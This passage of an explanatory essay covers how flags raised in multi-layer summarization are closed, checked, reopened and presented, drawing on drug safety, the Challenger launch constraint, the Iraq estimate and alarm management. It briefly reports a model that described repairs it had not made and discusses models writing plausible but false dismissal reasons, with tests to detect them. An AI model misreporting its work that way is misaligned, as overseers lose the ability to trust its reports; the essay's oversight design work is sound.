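By this measure, GPT-4o and the classifier are almost equally bad, and about one in five of their closures would be wrong. The classifier's better score comes from upholding very few lone answers. An engineer who looked at all 686 would find about one in four right, compared with about one flag in 28 at the pump maker's 2% false-alarm rate.

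He and colleagues think the judge failed because it shares the debaters' blind spots. That is plausible, but they tested only one judge, GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026. They also tuned the classifier's thresholds on small sets of questions with known answers, so it might do worse on new material. The classifier would have little to analyse in the pump example anyway, because the leaves work alone and don't debate.

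Changing what the judge reads seems to help more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which splits each model's argument into steps and merges the steps on which the models agree, leaving a tree that branches where they diverge. At each branching point, a judge sees the shared steps so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The researchers also trained the judge on examples in which the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

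They tested it on questions that a majority vote gets wrong although at least one model has the right answer, and separately on questions that the majority gets right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Method | Correct when only a minority was right | Correct when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% |
| A model that reads the full arguments | 6.7% | 89.6% |
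| A model that solves the problem again | 34.7% | 76.9% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% |

AgentAuditor also used 45% fewer tokens than the model that read the full arguments. When only a minority was right, its advantage was much smaller on AMC, a set of harder competition problems (82% against 73%). The underlying models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from the special training rather than from how the system presents the dispute.

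An adjudicator in a tree can receive disputes in the same form. For report 2,951, the accounts from node 12 and leaf 185 match on the pump running too fast after a battery change, but node 12 attributes this to a display reset, while leaf 185 recorded that the display was correct. The adjudicator has to check one sentence in the source and doesn't have to count the other flags that mention displays.

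AgentAuditor can't recover an answer that none of the models proposed. Mathematics problems always have an answer, but an incident report may not contain enough information to settle a flag, so a model that judges flags must be able to answer "cannot tell", which leaves the flag open. Models can reasonably close low-severity flags when someone else can check the evidence. For high-severity flags, they should only prepare the case and recommend a decision, because an error rate near one in five would be unacceptable for a pump that can overdose a patient.

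### A fixed list of grounds

If deciders can write any reason they like, they will sometimes write one that would fit any flag. Software security has tried to prevent this with a fixed list. Most programs contain components written by other people, and when someone discovers a vulnerability in a component, scanning tools flag every product that includes it. Many of these products are not at risk, and a vendor can say so in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which gives a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

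A vendor that chooses "not affected" must add either a standard justification or an explanation in its own words, called an impact statement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists five standard justifications.

| Justification | What the vendor is asserting | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the component | A copy is hidden inside another component |
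| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the faulty part | A later version of the product includes that part |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product contains the faulty code but never runs it | A rarely used feature does run it |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code runs, but an attacker cannot manipulate it | Attackers find another way to reach it |
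| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection stops the attack | The protection does not cover every form of the attack |

Each justification is a specific claim that someone else can try to disprove. The first is usually the easiest to check, because a program can search the product's list of components. The fourth is much harder to check, because it depends on everything an attacker might try.

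The impact statement is useful for unusual cases, but it also lets people bypass the list. The vendor usually makes the statement about its own product, much like a node that rules on a flag against its own summary.

A fixed list does not guarantee correct use either. Drug sponsors had three written criteria for expedited reports, yet 122 of the 160 reports in the FDA audit failed at least one. The sponsors tended to report too much, probably because not reporting was riskier for them. A busy engineer has the opposite incentive, since closing a flag shortens the queue.

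### Grounds for closing a pump flag

The pump maker could allow five grounds. The flag's status would still be only "open" or "closed", and every closure would also name one of these:

| Ground | Required evidence | When to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| The flag misreads the report | The full source passage, and a second reader who independently agrees | Someone corrects the report, or a later reader finds support for the flag |
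| An ordinary cause explains the event | A record of that cause for this pump and this event, such as a log showing that a nurse entered the wrong rate | The record proves wrong, or a similar event happens without that cause |
| A test did not reproduce the problem | The test named in the flag, its conditions, the number of trials and the results | Another event of the same kind |
| An existing safeguard prevents harm | A test of the safeguard on the same pump model | The safeguard changes, or harm occurs despite it |
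| The company has fixed the defect | Repair records for every affected pump, and a repeat of the test that revealed the defect | The problem returns after the repair |

A node with no stake in the matter could close low-severity flags on the first two grounds. Only an engineer should close high-severity flags, or close any flag on the other grounds.

The list of grounds deliberately omits some common reasons. "Duplicate" is not a ground because a merge link already records the connection without closing anything. "Isolated incident" is not a ground because it describes how many reports there are without explaining any of them. Under the US drug rule, some events are informative even as single cases, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that is rare and strongly associated with drugs. A single case of a pump delivering the wrong dose is also informative, but the engineer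 would have to compare failure rates to learn anything from a battery that runs flat early.

"Not enough information" is also not a ground for closing a flag, because a flag that nobody can settle should stay open, just as an event with an unknown cause counts as drug-related in the EU. "Risk accepted" is not a ground either. A manager may decide to keep using pumps with a known defect, but that decision gives no reason to think the flag was wrong. The decision belongs in the flag's history, and the flag stays open until the company fixes the defect.

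A closure on the third ground needs to include the number of trials because a few clean tests prove very little. Suppose a defect makes the display reset after one battery change in 50. An engineer who changes the battery 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^20). It would take 149 trials to bring that chance below 5%. An engineer who has time for only 20 can still close the flag, but a later reader should be able to see how weak the evidence was.

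### Reopening

Both drug-safety systems have rules for first judgements that turn out to be wrong. In the EU, significant new information about a case restarts the reporting clock at day zero, and the sponsor must send a follow-up report within 15 days. In the United States, if an investigation shows that an event qualified for an expedited report after all, the sponsor must send one within 15 days of that decision.

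The EU clock for a first report starts when the sponsor receives the minimum information. The ordinary US clock starts when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies, so a slow decision also delays the deadline. For deaths and life-threatening events, the US clock starts on receipt. In a summarization tree, the clock should start when a node raises or reopens a flag. If the deadline passes without a decision, the flag should stay open and go to the next person with authority.

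Any node should be able to reopen a flag without asking whoever closed it, if the node names evidence that was not considered when the flag was closed. If possible, a different person should make the new decision.

The search for similar flags has to include closed ones. US sponsors have a comparable duty to identify all earlier reports of similar reactions in each expedited report and analyse the new one in light of them. Suppose an engineer closes the flag for report 212 after 20 clean tests, before report 2,907 arrives. Under the invented odds used earlier for merge links, the chance of a display defect is 17% after report 212 alone, 12% after the clean tests, and 73% after report 2,907. If the software compared new flags only with open ones, the engineer would see report 2,907 as a single odd event with a 17% chance of being a defect, and might close that flag too.

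## Boilerplate reasons for dismissal and how to detect them

A perfunctory dismissal is a closure whose recorded reason satisfies the form but shows no sign that anyone examined the particular flag. Suppose an engineer decides that an ordinary cause explains the event in report 2,951 and closes its flag with the reason "Reviewed the pump's history. Consistent with user error. No further action needed." The evidence field names the pump's service record, and the engineer's name comes from a login. The checker accepts the closure because every required field contains text. But the same reason could be given for almost any other flag in the ledger, and it doesn't explain why the door would not close.

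### Why a required reason invites a stock reason

In the pump example, an engineer could close all 85 flags by pasting the same three sentences into each. At a minute per flag, this would take less than an hour and a half, compared with about 28 hours to examine them. Only three flags describe real defects, so the engineer would be right 82 times out of 85, or 96% of the time, without reading any of them. A manager who watches only the number of open flags will see no problem, and the three mistakes may go unnoticed until a pump injures someone.

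An engineer can give boilerplate reasons in good faith. After 40 false alarms in a row, it is reasonable to expect another and easy to paste in the reason that was true of the last one. Programmers who wrote empty exception handlers to satisfy Java's compiler were in a similar position.

When a language model writes the reason for dismissal, specific wording is much weaker evidence that the flag was examined. A person who invents a detailed reason has to do some work, such as looking up a serial number and thinking of a plausible cause, and at some point it is easier to examine the flag. A model can write "the log shows that a nurse entered 125 ml per hour instead of 25" as easily as "no fault found", whether or not it has read a log.

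### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. Doctors can override the alert, and many systems ask them for a reason. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Many alerts are irrelevant, so a high override rate is not necessarily bad. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

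If a doctor promises to monitor a patient and does so, the patient's record will show it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked for this evidence at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area. The practices' software already filtered out many unimportant alerts, yet doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides medically appropriate, then read the records to check whether the facts matched the stated reason.

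| Stated reason | Appropriate overrides | What the records confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | The prescriber did the monitoring in 43 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | The prescriber adjusted the dose or monitored as needed in 21 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | The patient had taken both drugs for long enough in 63 (81%) |
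| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | The notes contained a possible reason in 70 (88%) |

Prescribers who left the reason blank often had a defensible one, while the promises, the most reassuring option on the menu, were usually untrue. The comparison is not quite fair, because a possible reason is easier to find in a patient's notes than a test ordered within a set number of weeks. The sample also came from the prescribers who overrode most often.

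*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, shows how a weak requirement to give reasons can leave most overrides unexplained. Of about 4.2 million overridden alerts, 37.7% had no reason. For another 43.3%, the user chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which fits any approved override and so doesn't explain why a particular alert was overridden. Users typed their own reason 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

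Override rates can also show whether people consider how serious a warning is. According to *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, clinicians overrode 87.8% of alerts when the patient's earlier reaction had been life-threatening and 89% when it had not. They did respond to how closely the drug matched the recorded allergy, and overrode 69.9% of alerts with both a definite match and a life-threatening reaction. The pump maker can make the same comparison. If engineers close high-severity flags as often and as quickly as low-severity ones, the severity rating probably has little effect on their decisions.

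### Companies that must comply or explain

The UK has a code of good practice for company boards. A listed company may depart from a provision, for example by not appointing a senior independent director, but it must explain why in its annual report. Investors are supposed to read the explanation and object if it is poor.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found 1,576 departures from eight provisions, 17% of them unexplained. For most provisions, about two departures in ten had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one.

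To count as good, an explanation had to contain verifiable details specific to the company. The company BBA passed in 1998 by explaining that three directors had joined its board within the past 12 months and needed time to settle in before it chose a senior director. Reuters failed in 1999 because it wrote only that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present. This is a lenient test, because the researchers did not judge whether an explanation made business sense. Where they could check the facts, they found some explanations inaccurate.

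They also found little sign that investors read the explanations. Most companies repeated the same one each year until they eventually complied. Yet reading them might have paid, since companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than those that gave general explanations or none. (Other differences between the two groups may account for some of that gap.)

The code's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has usually been more positive. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) described explanations as "sometimes rather perfunctory", but only in a minority of cases. It cited a survey in which two thirds of the companies that departed from the code explained themselves in meaningful detail. FRC (2025) reported that explanations were increasingly clear and specific. However, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate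 Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25. After three decades of the code, it still called the quality of their explanations inconsistent and in need of improvement.

Part of the cause is that investors and their advisers tend to regard any departure with suspicion, even when a company explains it, according to guidance from the FRC (2026). Companies therefore claim full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better, and their reports reveal little about how they are run. The pump maker could create the same habit if managers questioned every unusual reason and let the familiar ones through, because engineers would soon learn which wording attracts no questions.

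### The launch constraint on the Space Shuttle

A reason can also be detailed, technical and sincere yet fail to address the warning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) documented a case where this happened repeatedly.

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of the Shuttle's booster rockets, with the second as a backup. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that hot gas had eroded the first ring by 0.171 inches and that the ring had never sealed. The second ring had held, but the gas had eroded it too. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the centre's problem assessment committee imposed a launch constraint in July. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint stayed in force until NASA had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds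 to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. The entry for the first stated that a leak check confirmed the position of the backup ring and that rings had survived 0.125 inches of erosion in tests. Mulloy testified that an analysis of the damage to the backup ring matched the test results. He argued that the joint could tolerate erosion, but the rule required grounds to believe that erosion would not occur. At least three of the six flights came back with erosion or gas leakage at a nozzle joint.

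According to the Presidential Commission's account, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. On 6 December, Brian Russell of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems. The reasons included test results, plans for future tests and the work of a team that was still looking for a solution. In its covering letter to NASA, Thiokol acknowledged that a full solution would take some time. Russell answered "Because I was asked to do it" when the chairman later asked him why he had wanted to close a problem that nobody had fixed.

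On 23 January 1986, staff marked the seal problem closed in the tracking system. They cited two documents, one of which was Thiokol's plan for improving the seals, evidence that the seals still needed improving. Mulloy and a colleague testified that the entry was a mistake, because they had rejected Thiokol's request to close the problem and staff had acted on the request letter while it was still under review. But the quality staff who alerted managers to open problems relied on that system, so nobody raised this one at the final reviews. Challenger launched on 28 January and broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The Commission found that it had flown with no record of a waiver or an explicit constraint.

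The false closure did not by itself cause the accident. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two sections of the rocket. The field joints had their own problem report, with no constraint, and staff closed it the same day. Mulloy had also waived the constraint six times already and might have done so again.

The rules for closing pump flags would have blocked this closure, because a plan to repair a defect is not a record of a repair. They would not have stopped the waivers, which left the problem open and let the flights continue. To stop those, every recurrence should go to someone other than the person who last decided to proceed despite the open flag. By the sixth waiver, the new reviewer would have had several failed predictions to read.

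### Whether a model's reason reflects its decision

When a model closes a flag, the reason it gives is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the decision. In Morrissey's system for summarizing policy documents, discussed earlier, a model described repairs it had not made.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether models make better decisions when they have to explain them. They took more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked five models whether each solution met the requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

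Models often rejected correct programs, and more detailed prompts made this worse. This is surprising because the third prompt demanded extra work only for a "no", which would give a busy person a motive to answer "yes". Jin and Chen suggest that asking for explanations and corrections can bias a model towards finding something wrong. They also warn that an explanation may sound persuasive without supporting the verdict.

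The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer the newest by late 2026, and judging code differs from judging incident reports. The study can't show whether a model that has to justify its closures would close too many flags or too few. But it gives good reason not to assume that requiring an explanation makes a model more careful.

Jin and Chen's remedy is more useful than asking for a better explanation. They treat the model's proposed correction as a prediction and run tests on both the original program and the corrected one. If the original passes, the fault the model reported was probably imaginary.

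The software can test a reason by changing the evidence behind it. Suppose a model closes the flag for report 2,951, citing a log that shows a nurse entered the wrong rate. The software reruns the model with a log in which the rate is correct. If the model still closes the flag, the log probably wasn't why it did so the first time. The software should run both versions several times, because a model's answer can vary by chance. This test can expose a false explanation, but a model that passes may still have relied on the log for the wrong reason.

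### When required reasons help

In all the failures so far, the person giving the reason expected nobody to read it. A trial by Meeker and colleagues changed that expectation for doctors who prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics can't treat. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that many of these doctors already know the guidelines, so more education may achieve little. An engineer who pastes a stock reason probably also knows they shouldn't.

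The researchers randomly assigned whole medical practices to receive up to three interventions. Every combination was possible, from none to all three, which made eight groups and allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of each intervention separately. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* describes how the interventions worked:

- The software suggested other treatments.
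- A prompt asked the doctor to type a justification for overriding the alert, which other people could then see.
- Doctors received emails comparing their own rate of antibiotic prescribing with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing among their peers.

Unlike the menus in the Saudi hospitals, the second intervention requires doctors to type a justification, which takes more effort than choosing one, and to expect that a colleague may read it. Either difference could make a doctor reconsider before prescribing, even if nobody audits the text.

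*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* reviews randomized trials in pediatric outpatient care and supports this approach. Interventions that used accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than diagnostic tests, digital tools or communication training did on their own. The pattern held among trials with a lower risk of bias. But the review groups accountability with feedback, so it can't show how much a written justification achieves alone.

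The pump maker can use both. It should post each reason under the engineer's name where other engineers will see it, and regularly tell each engineer how many of their closures a second reader overturned. It should not rank engineers by how many flags they close, because that would reward them for giving stock reasons.

### The case against writing reasons down

Written reasons take time, and US regulators don't require them for one large group of decisions, those not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators confirmed this in October 2025. FinCEN had encouraged banks to document these decisions since at least 2006 but had never required it. If a bank does keep a record, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may justify more.

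FinCEN argued that banks should not spend resources on work that gives investigators nothing useful. The argument is strong when a bank makes very many decisions. A bank that dismisses 100,000 alerts and spends three minutes writing up each one uses 5,000 hours that its staff could spend investigating the suspicious cases. If most of the text is boilerplate, the records can't help an auditor either.

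The same guidance shows how paperwork can grow without anyone requiring it. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat this suggestion as a duty to review the customer separately after every report, and the regulators had to state that no such duty exists.

For the pump maker, giving 85 reasons at three minutes each takes a little over four hours, much less than the 28 hours needed to examine the flags. The benefit is also greater, because a stated reason lets anyone further up the tree disagree with it and lets the software reopen the flag when the evidence behind its closure changes.

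The regulators are right, though, that a reason can be short, since a minimum word count would only produce longer boilerplate. To close a low-severity flag, one sentence and a pointer to the evidence are enough, such as "Battery was six years old; see service record, page 2."

### Five tests of a recorded reason

No single test can reliably identify a perfunctory dismissal, and each can be gamed, but several can show which closures someone should reread.

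The first test is whether the reason would fit another flag. Software removes the flag's identifier and any serial numbers from the reason, then asks a model which of five flags the reason was written for. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so if the model picks the right flag for only a quarter of a decider's reasons, the decider is probably writing boilerplate. A decider can defeat this test by copying a few words from the flag into a stock sentence.

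The second test catches that trick by asking whether the reason cites evidence that the flag did not already contain. Three possible reasons for closing the flag on report 2,951 show the difference:

| Recorded reason | Could it fit another flag? | Does it add evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with user error." | Yes | No |
| "The pump ran fast and the door would not close, which is consistent with user error." | Hardly | No |
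| "The pump's log shows that a nurse entered 125 ml per hour instead of 25." | Hardly | Yes, if the log exists and belongs to this pump |

A program can confirm that the log exists, that the serial number matches and that the log contains the quoted entry. A decider can still pass this check by citing a genuine but irrelevant document, so a reader has to judge whether the evidence supports the closure. Even the third reason leaves the door unexplained. An exception is needed when a decider believes that the flag misreads the report, because the decider then has to cite the report itself. In that case, the new evidence is the part of the passage that the flag left out, along with the second reader's opinion.

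The third test, counting repeated reasons, takes the least work. Software removes names and numbers, then counts how often the same wording occurs. It would immediately have found "physician approved override" in the Saudi hospitals. A model can easily defeat this test by wording the same empty reason 85 different ways, so the software should also count how often closures rely on the same document. Repetition can be innocent, though, since an honest engineer would write 30 nearly identical reasons if one faulty batch of batteries caused 30 flags.

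Fourth, the software can record how long each decision took. An engineer who opens a flag, cites a 12-page service record and closes the flag within 15 seconds has not read the record. But an engineer who knows about this test can leave the flag on the screen without reading the record, and a minimum time would only teach everyone to wait. Logging whether the engineer opened the cited document is more informative. Decision time is meaningless for a model, but the software can check which documents it supplied to the model. A reason that relies on a document the model never received is false.

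The fifth test takes the most work. A second decider receives the flag, the source and the available evidence, and decides without seeing the first decision or the reason for it. The reason is hidden because a fluent explanation can persuade a reader who would otherwise have noticed the anomaly.

Agreement between the two can be misleading because most flags are false alarms. Suppose each decider closes 80 of the 85 flags and leaves 5 open, but only one flag is on both lists of five. They agree on 77 flags, or 91%, although they disagree about nearly all the flags that either of them thought worth keeping open. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

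kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two people who each close 80 of 85 flags at random would agree 88.9% of the time. Kappa is (0.906 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889), or about 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, people who judged drug-alert overrides against written criteria had kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, so good agreement is possible.

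Two deciders can also agree because they make the same mistake. This is likely if both are copies of one model, or if both are engineers who expect every flag to be false. The second decider should be a different model or a person from another team. Any disagreement should reopen the flag, since otherwise the first decider could ignore the second.

### How many closures to read again

A company that can't repeat every decision will probably check a random sample, which is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose deciders have closed all 85 flags and 3 of the closures are wrong. The chance that a random 20 contain none of the three is:

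(65 × 64 × 63) / (85 × 84 × 83) = 0.44

The sample therefore has only a 56% chance of including at least one wrong closure, and about a 1% chance of including all three. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have to check 54 closures, which would take 18 hours at 20 minutes each. These figures assume that the checker recognizes every wrong closure in the sample.

Choosing closures by severity works better. If 12 of the 85 flags are high-severity and include the three real defects, checking all 12 takes four hours and covers every mistake. The company can then also check any closures that look suspicious on the quicker tests.

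Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the remaining closures, because a leaf may have rated a serious flag too low and a skilled evader can pass every simple test. The sample will be weak, since if one of the other 73 closures is wrong, checking 8 at random has an 11% chance of including it. The software should draw the sample only after the deciders have finished, so that nobody knows in advance which reasons reviewers will read.

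## Presenting flags to the final reader

A flag can survive every layer and still go unread because the final reader stops before reaching it. In the pump example, 85 flags reach the root. Reading a record, its source passage and its history takes perhaps three minutes, so all 85 take four and a quarter hours, not counting any pump tests. A manager with half an hour will get through ten. If the software lists flags by leaf number, the one from leaf 185 about the broken latch will be roughly sixtieth, so the manager won't reach it.

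The report therefore needs to list the flags in a sensible order, with a one-line summary of each and a quick way to reach its evidence. At 15 seconds per line, a reader can scan all 85 flags in about 21 minutes and then open the records that matter. But writing these lines is another round of summarizing, which can lose a warning that every earlier layer kept.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

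In September 2002, as the United States debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked the intelligence agencies for a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies issued the assessment, a secret National Intelligence Estimate, on 1 October, after about three weeks of work instead of the usual several months. Three days later the CIA published a shorter public version, known as the White Paper.

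The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the Department of Energy, and the head of Air Force intelligence disagreed with parts of the estimate. The declassified text (CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002)) and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) show where the main dissents appeared and what happened to them.

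| Who dissented | What they doubted | Place in the full estimate | In the White Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| INR | That Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | A statement at the end of the opening summary, the "key judgments" | Missing, except that "most analysts" held the main view |
| Energy, supported by INR | That Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | A sentence in parentheses in the key judgments, INR's statement after them, and an annex | "Some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons, with no agency named |
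| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons | A note in the key judgments | Missing, except for another "most analysts" |
| INR | That Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | The annex on aluminium tubes | Missing, along with the claim itself |

The full estimate met the no-silent-drop rule because it included all four dissents, but a reader could easily miss the last one, INR's objection to the uranium claim. INR had written its objection for the nuclear section. Late in the drafting, staff moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex, split INR's text in two, and mistakenly put the sentence about uranium in the annex too. INR's analysts edited the new draft without noticing. The uranium claim was on page 24, and the sentence calling it "highly dubious" was on page 84.

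The passage on page 24 didn't refer readers to page 84. The key judgments mentioned page 84 only once, next to a line about when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. One INR analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that many readers don't read beyond the key judgments.

The White Paper lost more when its drafters removed "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several assessments into statements of fact. They also cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but kept an estimate of its size. They added that Iraq could potentially use biological weapons against the US homeland, a phrase that was not in the corresponding judgment in the estimate.

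Officials gave ordinary reasons for these changes. The official in charge had told the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whose name the paper would carry. Others said they never describe disagreements between agencies in public documents, because Iraq might learn which cover story sounded believable. The second reason has some merit, but it would not justify removing the doubts from a version for readers cleared to see them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the White Paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also noted that the unnamed dissenters on the tubes and the drones were widely regarded as the government's main experts on those subjects.

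Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme after the 2003 invasion. But better presentation would not have corrected every error. The key judgments contain no dissent on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and several analysts told the committee that more time would not have changed their main conclusions.

The uranium dissent suggests that a summarization tree should attach each flag to the sentence it disputes. If the final report describes battery-change reports as routine, the words "disputed by L185-1" should appear after that sentence and stay with it if an editor moves it.

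The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words in the secret text that were missing from the public White Paper. The comparison appeared only after the White House had released extracts from the secret text in July 2003. Software can produce this kind of comparison in seconds for every shortened version, and someone should read it before that version goes out.

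### How many warnings a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long experience with too many warnings. In a control room, each alarm should mean that something needs the operator's attention. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) collects the usual limits from two standards, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, and an industry guide, EEMUA 191.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
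|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes in normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after a long period, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5, or 10 in EEMUA 191 | More than 20 |

The first limit allows about ten minutes for an operator to assess a problem, act, and see the plant respond. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example at more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five. (The figures from EEMUA 191 come from its third edition. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth, so a designer should check the current values.)

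An explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 showed how dangerous an alarm flood can be. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the accident. At the target rate, they would have received about 30 in that time. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the accident led the regulator to examine alarm systems more critically and issue guidance on them. One principle of the guidance is that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out.

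The limits are hard to meet. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. They concluded that the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes was achievable, but only about a third of the consoles met it.

Someone reading flags has more time than a control-room operator, because a pump report can usually wait an hour, unlike a rising pressure. The numbers therefore don't transfer directly, but 85 flags arriving with the final report would count as a flood in any control room. The software should send each high-severity flag to an engineer as soon as a leaf raises it. Engineers may then have decided many of the flags by the time the root finishes.

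The same guidance recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. A much larger share of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that someone has set the priorities badly. If 12 of the 85 pump flags are high-severity, the share is 14%, which isn't worrying in itself because the leaves have already filtered out the ordinary reports. At 60%, the label would no longer help the reader choose what to read first.

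### Latched alarms

An ordinary alarm clears when the measurement that triggered it returns to normal. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, defines a latched alarm in *3.1.13 LatchingAlarm* as one that stays active until an operator resets it. Its *4.8 Alarms* explains that alarms latch because some problems need a physical inspection or a series of tests before anyone can be sure they are over.

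Flags need latching for the same reason. The pump in report 2,951 may have run normally the next day, and a hundred later reports may describe nothing worse than flat batteries, but neither means the latch has been repaired.

### Silencing a warning for a while

A latched alarm that nobody can deal with yet becomes a nuisance, and people learn to ignore it. Control rooms have a remedy called shelving, in which an operator hides an alarm for a limited time. According to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, from a consultancy, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682 now require control systems to offer it. The details vary between products, but several rules would suit flags:

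- The operator must give a reason and a duration. AVEVA, which makes control-room software, offers a choice of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 hours.
- Operators can't shelve the most serious alarms. AVEVA's default allows shelving only for medium and low severity.
- Extensions don't restart the clock. In Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List*, the maximum period runs from the first time the operator shelved the alarm. Without this rule, renewing a 12-hour period twice a day would silence an alarm for good.
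- There is a limit on how often an operator can shelve the same alarm. Elipse's *Shelving alarms in E3Alarm* describes such a limit, and an alarm whose time runs out returns as unacknowledged, as if nobody had seen it.
- A fault makes the alarm visible again. Under OPC Foundation's *5.8.17.1 Overview*, if a restarted system can't determine whether an alarm was on the shelf, it must treat the alarm as unshelved.

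Shelved alarms should also remain visible somewhere. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving* describes a control system that moves them to a separate panel. But the system doesn't require a reason for shelving, and shelving automatically marks any waiting alerts as acknowledged, so a later reader could think someone had dealt with them.

An engineer who has ordered a replacement latch for a test could hide a medium-severity pump flag until the part arrives. The flag stays open and is still included in every count. Its history records who hid it, why and until when, and the report lists it under "waiting". On the expiry date, it returns to the main list as unread.

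### A layout for the final report

Suppose engineers have reviewed the pump flags before the report goes to the head of safety. They have closed 79 and left 6 open. For 4 of the 79, someone objected to the closure and a second engineer closed the flag again. Software writes the first line of the report from the ledger: "85 flags: 6 open, 4 closed despite an objection, 75 closed without one."

*Open flags come first*, each in its originator's words. Two of the entries might look like this:

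| Flag | Originator's words | Severity | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14-1 and L182-1, linked: two events, two reports | "Infusion ended early. Someone had replaced the battery, and the screen had gone back to the default rate." "Pump ran faster than set after a battery change. Display was back at the default rate." | High | Change the battery repeatedly on the same model and check the display each time |
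| L185-1 | "Pump ran faster than set after a battery change. Display was correct. Door would not close." | High | Run the same pump with the door open and measure the rate |

The originator's words may be clumsy or too technical for a manager, so an editor can add a signed explanation under them. Replacing the second entry with a smoother phrase, such as "Battery and door issues under review", would omit that a pump ran too fast.

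*Disputed closures* come next, with both opinions, as in the EU's drug-trial reports. For example:

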